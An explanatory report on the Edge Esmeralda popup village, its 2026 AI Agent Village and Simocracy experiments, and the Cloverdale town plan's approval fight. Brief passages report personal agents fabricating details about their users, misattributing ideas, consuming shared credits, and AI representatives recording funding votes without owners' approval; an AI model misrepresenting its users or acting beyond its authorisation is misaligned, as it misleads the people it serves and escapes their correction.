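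Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether a trustworthy AI could keep pace with a hostile one. The gaps matter because alignment research and evaluations bear directly on that question, while a programme about privacy and distributed computing mostly does not.

### The Agent Village of 2026

In 2026 the second week, from 8 to 14 June, covered AI agents, privacy-preserving systems, neurotechnology and governance design. The main AI project, the Agent Village, ran all month. Ivan Vendrov, an independent researcher, led it with Kosters and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the project. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. In practice it takes time, so most possible deals never happen, but AI agents might negotiate cheaply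 enough to make more of them possible. Researchers had mostly studied cooperation between agents in simulations, and a village offered a chance to study it with real people and their real plans.

Participants who signed up each received an agent with its own memory and messaged it through Telegram. The organisers had announced that they would use OpenClaw (Edge Esmeralda, 2026), but the agents they hosted ran on Hermes, another open-source system. An agent could read the village calendar, reserve a place at a session, search transcripts of talks and negotiate with other agents.

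*We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) reports 239 agents and 4,866 messages from participants, or about twenty messages per agent over the month. The typical user was therefore curious rather than dependent. Kosters, Law and Vendrov ran the experiment themselves and are fairly open about what went wrong. Most early questions were practical, such as where dinner was or which talks to attend. The agents processed 17.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or about 3.6 million for every message they received, and much of that was presumably background work and negotiation.

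Index Network, which had won one of the Cosmos Institute's truth-seeking grants the year before, built the system for introductions. A participant might tell an agent that they wanted a co-founder, a hiking partner or a home for an 85-pound dog. The software looked for someone with a matching interest, and the two people's agents then discussed whether to introduce them. Either agent could ask questions, request evidence or decline the match. The two people heard about the match only if both agents approved it.

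| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wishes that participants told their agents | 505 |
| Possible connections the software found | 9,688 |
| Suggestions it showed to people | 572 |
| Introductions that led to a chat | 147 |

About a quarter of the suggestions led to a conversation, which is a good rate for introductions between strangers. Successful negotiations took the agents a median of 4.9 seconds, but the median time from finding a match to both people agreeing was still twenty hours. The figures don't measure how many of these people would have met anyway, since the village held many shared dinners. The organisers offered agents to everyone staying several days, so there was no randomly chosen group without agents for comparison.

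More introductions also created more work. After one talk, four or five people messaged Vendrov to ask for a meeting, and scheduling them became a burden. Kosters and colleagues conclude that agents can serve their individual users faithfully and still create problems for the group. This is the experiment's most useful finding for AI safety, because most alignment research is about whether one system does what one user or developer wants.

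Some agents misrepresented even their own users. One early tester found the setup smooth but then discovered that the agent had made up details about them. Other agents credited people with ideas they had never had.

The design was also less decentralised than it looked. Every participant had a separate agent, but the hosted agents ran on one company's cloud servers, reached their language models through one supplier and relied on Index Network for introductions. When dozens of people signed up at once during the first workshop, the system could not handle the load and Kosters's demonstration failed on stage. Agents later used up credits they shared with others.

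### When agents handed out money

Simocracy, a project led by Protocol Labs, let participants create AI representatives called Sims, each with written values and a style of speaking. The 82 Sims considered 35 proposals for spending a community fund of $10,000. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim wrote out its reasoning and estimated how much good each extra dollar given to a proposal would do. A program combined these estimates to assign that round's $1,000. The funded proposals included 3D-printer filament, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

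One owner thought their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. The owners did not approve the final allocation before the system recorded it. NSNodes' newsletter *Nodes Digest #25* calls the allocations "simulated" and notes that no agent had the standing to carry out its recommendations. Kosters and colleagues describe the fund as real but agree that such representatives would need rules for authorisation, correction and appeal before making serious decisions. They also worry that people who leave politics to an agent will read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments. The Truth-Seeking AI track had raised much the same concern about AI and human judgment a year earlier.

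During the month, Oshyan built Agent Commons, a public forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. Other participants made shared virtual worlds for the agents and a version of the party game Werewolf. ClawCon (2026), a gathering for people who build personal agents, was free and open to anyone, with eight short demonstrations scheduled at the Loft for 20 June.

### What carried over from 2025

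The label d/acc had become less prominent by 2026. The Cosmos Institute's list of topics for the AI week includes privacy and governance but not d/acc. The institute went from teaching a four-day seminar to helping run a month-long experiment, which produced far more public evidence than any of the 2025 tracks.

The clearest links between the two years are organisations and software. In 2025 World sponsored a residency, and one of the residency's developers, Mateo Moragues, spent the month connecting World to EdgeOS, the village's software for tickets and events. A year later World supplied World ID so that people could show there was a human behind an agent, and the agents used EdgeOS to look up sessions and reserve places for their owners.

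## How does the village serve the plan for a permanent community?

Devon Zuegel says she started with a popup village because people who build a town usually wait years to learn whether the design works, and by then the streets are in place. After the 2024 edition, she wrote that her company would be "laying our plans in concrete" within a few years and needed quicker ways to learn.

She divides what a month can test into "hardware" (streets, buildings and infrastructure) and "software" (events, routines and culture). Healdsburg is suited to testing both because it already has a central plaza, restaurants and venues within walking distance of one another. The organisers could use these for a month and then decide what to copy in Cloverdale.

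### Lessons from the first summer

Three of the six lessons Zuegel lists concern the physical design of a town. She says the organisers learned what makes a great town square, which restaurant layouts and acoustics suit a nightly communal dinner, and how far apart two places can be before the walk feels too long. The other three are about how to include children without lowering the level of the expert sessions, how to make local residents feel welcome, and how little structure a group needs for its members to start things themselves. Her example of the last is a shelter that Nick Foley and Anson Yu built with other participants, using solar panels, in a burned redwood forest. It became the site of a night market, where donations paid for 350 new redwoods.

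Zuegel lists the subjects without giving the answers, such as what distance proved too far or what kind of restaurant worked best, so another planner could not use the results.

Some features of the Cloverdale plan do match the list. Jes Slavik, the master planner, describes a central "piazza" surrounded by shops and amenities, and connected routes for walkers, cyclists and drivers. The company has also asked Cloverdale restaurants if they want to run small outlets inside the hotel, similar to how Healdsburg's restaurants took turns hosting dinners.

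But squares and connected streets are standard in New Urbanist plans. In *Sonoma Development Hopes to Break California's New Urbanist Drought*, an August 2026 article in CP&DR, a newsletter for Californian planners, Zuegel traces her ideas to Chautauqua and to visits to recently built towns, and does not mention the popup. No published design decision can be traced to the popup with confidence. Cloverdale's officials may have changed the drawings more than the popup did, since former mayor Todd Lands says the company adopted every suggestion he made.

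The company will also design only part of the permanent community. It intends to prepare the land, install the infrastructure and put up some communal buildings, then leave the rest to other developers. Michael Yarne, its director of development, says those developers will have wide freedom over details such as rooflines and the distance between houses and the street. The organisers' lessons about dining rooms will therefore help only if the company builds the dining rooms itself or persuades whoever does to follow its advice.

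The popup is more useful for testing the community's social programme than its physical design. A developer can study squares in existing towns, but cannot easily learn whether people will come to a particular series of talks and dinners without running it. CNU, citing the organisers, says the 2026 edition attracted 850 people. Its writer could not recall another New Urbanist project that held an event of that size before construction.

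### Chautauqua as a model

Chautauqua has about 4,000 permanent residents. It can draw more than 7,000 visitors a day in summer and about 100,000 over the year, according to the Healdsburg Tribune. Zuegel heard Jane Goodall speak and the Beach Boys play there as a child. She returned to live there during the Covid pandemic.

She values the trust between neighbours as much as the programme. In *Can the Esmeralda Land Company Win Over the City of Cloverdale?*, a November 2025 podcast from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, she recalls a visitor losing the diamond from an engagement ring. The whole town searched for two days, and someone found the diamond and returned it. She also remembers people sitting on their porches and waving to everyone who walked past.

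New Urbanists have long admired Chautauqua's compact layout, but CNU says nobody has tried to recreate its social life. A month-long popup can reproduce the lectures and shared meals fairly well. It is a weaker test of trust, because Chautauqua's trust grew among families who returned to the same houses for generations, while participants in Healdsburg leave after four weeks at most. Some come back the next year. A high return rate would be the best evidence that the same kind of attachment is forming, but the organisers have not published the rate.

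### What the company wants to build

The site is 266 acres of former industrial land in the southeast of Cloverdale, a city of 8,667 people. It once held a sawmill, a gravel mine and a plant that treated wood with preservatives. Nearly two decades ago, Cloverdale approved the Alexander Valley Resort there, with a hotel, houses and a golf course, but nobody built it. The city's municipal code still has a zoning district for the resort in *Chapter 18.08*.

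Esmeralda would put buildings on about a third of the land and drop the golf course. According to CP&DR, the approved programme consists of 605 homes, a 160-room hotel, restaurants, offices, a daycare centre, playing fields and a school up to the sixth grade. Another 123 acres would stay undeveloped. The company has also proposed an amphitheatre, a public park and a path called the Necklace Trail to connect the new streets with the existing city. If two or three people lived in each home, Cloverdale's population would grow by 14 to 21 per cent.

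The company plans to build the hotel first because its income would help pay for everything else. At an open house in February 2026, the company expected the hotel to have 125 to 200 rooms in a cluster of small buildings around a public space. Starting with a hotel also suits a community that starts with visitors. A 160-room hotel could sleep most of the 250 or so people the organisers expected to stay for all of the 2025 popup, if they shared rooms. Weekend crowds would still need beds elsewhere. Anyone could rent the amphitheatre, which the company sees as another source of revenue.

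Zuegel argues that the plan has to be this large. She told CP&DR that walkable streets add financial risk, and that a single walkable block adds the risk without the benefit because people still have to drive to a café or a park. With several hundred homes, residents can run their daily errands within the neighbourhood. But having their own café, school and square also gives them fewer reasons to go into the rest of Cloverdale, which is one of local people's concerns.

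### Land, money and who pays

The company has an option on the land, which gives it the exclusive right to buy from the private owner. As of August 2026, it had not bought the land. An option lets a developer seek planning permission before committing the full price, and walk away at a modest loss if it doesn't get permission. That protects the investors, but does little to reassure people such as Mary Ann Brigham, a former mayor who spent twenty years on the council. She told KQED that this was about the sixth project she had seen for Cloverdale, and that the others had used up the city's time and money and then disappeared.

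Esmeralda had 19 investors in November 2025. Zuegel would not name them, but described them as small and medium-sized backers from the Bay Area, typically families who hope to live there. She says conventional lenders avoid New Urbanist projects because they find them unfamiliar, so she raised most of the money through people she knew, some of whom had never invested in property. If many of the investors move in, they will have a reason to care about the place as well as the return, but the first buyers may then come from outside Cloverdale. Residents cannot check Zuegel's description of the investors while the names are secret.

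Brigham expects the buyers to be wealthy technology workers who leave their houses empty for much of the year. She said the company had talked about affordable homes at around $500,000 and others at $2 million or $3 million, prices she associated with Healdsburg. The plan has no homes with legal limits on price or rent, because Cloverdale has already met its state targets for affordable housing. The company promises homes that are "affordable by design", mostly through a mix of apartments, condominiums and houses. Smaller homes tend to cost less, but nothing would keep their prices down if the neighbourhood became fashionable.

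The developers estimate that Esmeralda would bring Cloverdale more than $4 million a year, or roughly $460 for each current resident. The city's economy has struggled since 1994, when a highway bypass took through traffic out of the centre. The site lacks full water, sewage and electrical connections, and the city manager told the Tribune that the company would have to complete them "on their dime". Yarne agrees that the city would owe nothing if the project failed. He adds that the company is "getting creative" with property and hotel taxes, which suggests that some of the new tax income would pay for the project's own infrastructure. The city could therefore keep less than $4 million a year if the estimate counts everything the project would generate.

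### The weeks on building towns

The popup also brings together people who work on projects like Zuegel's. In 2025 the organisers ran a track called Cities of Tomorrow. In the last week of the 2026 edition, from 22 to 27 June, Zuegel and Kevin Fishner hosted Environments of Tomorrow, which covered founding towns as a separate subject.

According to Edge Esmeralda, the town-building sessions covered charters, governance, zoning and land assembly (acquiring enough neighbouring parcels for a town). Another group covered architecture, housing and public space. Andrea Gallagher led a third on schools, including which schools a new town needs to keep families. The organisers invited founders and staff of new towns, architects, teachers, policy specialists and residents trying to keep their small towns alive.

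These subjects are close to the decisions Zuegel faces. A county agenda lists at least nine parcels for the Cloverdale site, and the approved plan includes a school. The week probably came too late to affect the street layout, since county officials had the plan on their agenda from January. It could still help with questions that come after approval, such as who runs the public programme and how residents decide things together. The Registry, a property trade publication, describes a nonprofit called the Esmeralda Institute that would run public events.

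The invitation also named three projects as signs that new towns are possible: Bennet in Utah, Próspera in Honduras and California Forever in Solano County. Próspera is a privately governed zone with its own regulations, and is among the best-known examples for people interested in network states. Cloverdale's residents compare Esmeralda most often to California Forever. Town founders can learn from all three projects, but the list made it harder for Zuegel to persuade local people that hers had nothing to do with such schemes.

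### How the popup affected opinion in Cloverdale

The company told Cloverdale about the popup from early on. Before the 2025 edition, Zuegel and Janine Leger invited residents to an open house at the city's history museum, saying they hoped to bring similar activities to the resort site. Edge Esmeralda's registration page lists 43 people as having gone, compared with 17 for the equivalent evening in Healdsburg. The organisers served local food and wine and offered residents free entry to the popup on Wednesdays.

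Lands, who was mayor at the time of the KQED podcast, at first ridiculed the popup. "I called them Utopia," he told KQED, and he also used the name Emerald City. He suspected a link with California Forever. By the autumn of 2025 he had become a supporter, and he said no developer had ever worked with him so closely. He liked the bicycle lanes to the city centre and the parks open to everyone. He credits his change of mind to meetings with the company and its willingness to revise the plan, and does not say that anything that happened in Healdsburg influenced him.

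California Forever bought land in secret with money from some of Silicon Valley's richest people, and it met strong opposition when the public found out. Zuegel watched this happen and decided to involve residents early. Her team met the city manager, the mayor and every council member, and held public meetings before submitting formal plans. Esmeralda is also much smaller than California Forever and lies inside an existing city. The two projects are most alike in their planning style and technology money, and critics can also point to the secrecy about investors. Yarne told CP&DR that he loves California Forever's "audacity and the vision".

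Close to 300 people came to the open house on 5 February 2026, many of them sceptical. When Zuegel kept bringing up Chautauqua, one man shouted, "You are not in New York, you're in Cloverdale, California!" The Healdsburg Tribune reported that the sceptics objected less to the houses than to Zuegel's connections with AI, cryptocurrency and movements for new states. City planners cannot reject a project on those grounds. The Tribune thought the subject came up largely because she had used the popup to promote Esmeralda, and that phrases such as "high-agency people" did not help.

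She told the paper that the popup draws more than 1,000 people each summer, but the organisers' counts clearly support that figure only for 2024.

Asked how much technology has to do with Esmeralda, the company answers "not at all", according to KQED. It describes the project as housing built in a denser and more sociable way, and attributes the popup's sessions on AI and cryptocurrency to its closeness to Silicon Valley. The answer is fair for the buildings, since nothing in the plan for homes, a hotel and a park depends on a particular technology, although a CP&DR (2024) news brief called the project a "tech-inspired community". The answer is less convincing for the programme. If the popup is a prototype of life in Esmeralda, its AI sessions are part of what the company is trying out, unless they have little to do with the future community, in which case the popup is a poorer prototype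 than Zuegel claims.

She also describes the project differently to different audiences. She tells people who might attend the popup that she is "building a town", and calls Esmeralda "the permanent village". In Cloverdale she calls it "a new neighborhood" of the city. The second description is more accurate legally, because the land is within the city limits and the council decides what happens there. The first is closer to the social life she has in mind, with its own square, school and public programme. Both could be true of the same 605 homes, but they make different promises about who the place is for. The first suggests to participants that they can help found something, while the second suggests to residents that their city will grow a little.

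### From the first hearing to the council's vote

Cloverdale's council and planning commission scheduled their first formal hearing on the project for 12 November 2025. At the time, the company hoped for final approval by early 2026. It asked for a specific plan, which sets the rules for one part of a city, along with design standards, a map for dividing the land and a 25-year agreement. Such agreements usually protect developers from later changes in local rules.

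The county's Airport Land Use Commission, which checks plans for land near airports, had the proposal on its January agenda, according to Permit Sonoma's *ALUC Meeting Agenda* (2026). The proposal was listed again for a special meeting in February and on the March agenda. Lands was listed as a commissioner representing the county's cities.

By then contamination was becoming the main dispute. The wood treatment plant covered eight acres, and Jennifer Sullivan, a Cloverdale resident, says it discharged harmful chemicals into the soil and groundwater. The suspected pollutants include petroleum and pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative. In KQED's *As New North Bay Neighborhood Nears Approval, Environmental Concerns Weigh Heavily* (2026), Sullivan says construction could bring the chemicals back to the surface.

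At the February open house the company quoted a judgment by state water officials that "current site conditions pose little risk to human health or the environment". Sullivan is concerned about what happens when builders disturb the site, which the quoted sentence does not cover. The company acknowledged that about 9 per cent of the land, near the planned hotel, needs more testing and cleaning before anyone can build on it. Yarne says that finishing the clean-up is the whole point of redeveloping such a site.

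The legal dispute is over how much new environmental review the project needs. Cloverdale had a 2009 environmental impact report, written for the resort. California law lets a city add a short addendum to an old report if the changes do not create serious new environmental effects. If they do, the city needs a subsequent report, with new analysis and a public comment period. Citizen Portal's *Residents urge new environmental review for Esmeralda; council to explain city process* (2026), an AI-written summary of a March council meeting, describes Sullivan and others asking for a subsequent report. Another speaker, Dana Starr, asked who would bear the risk if low-paid hotel staff worked near contaminated ground. The city attorney replied that the council could require a new report when the addendum came before it. CP&DR's August article confirms that residents were demanding a full review.

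Supporters pointed to what might happen if Esmeralda were not built. Neena Hanchett, who directs the Cloverdale Chamber of Commerce, noted that the land is private and its owner could sell it to someone whose project the city could not control. She also feared that without growth the city would be left with an ageing population and no money to repair its water pipes and streets. The chamber itself had not endorsed Esmeralda.

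CP&DR reported on 17 November 2026 that the council had approved the project by four votes to none after more than three hours of public debate. It didn't give the date of the vote, which KQED had expected on 7 October. The council adopted the specific plan, accepted the addendum and amended the General Plan, the city's long-term land-use policy. According to CP&DR, no proposal for the north of the county had been as big or as disputed for decades.

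The vote establishes local political support for now, but opponents still believe the city relied on an outdated review. CP&DR's report mentions no lawsuit or ballot measure. Court challenges to the review are usually due within thirty days after the city files notice of its decision, so the deadline may already have passed.

The company still needs a grading permit for the whole site, a review of each phase and permits for individual buildings. At the open house in February, Yarne promised that earthwork would not start for at least 18 months, which means August 2027 at the earliest. Even if the hotel is built quickly after that, Edge Esmeralda will probably have to rely on existing rooms in Healdsburg for at least two more summers.
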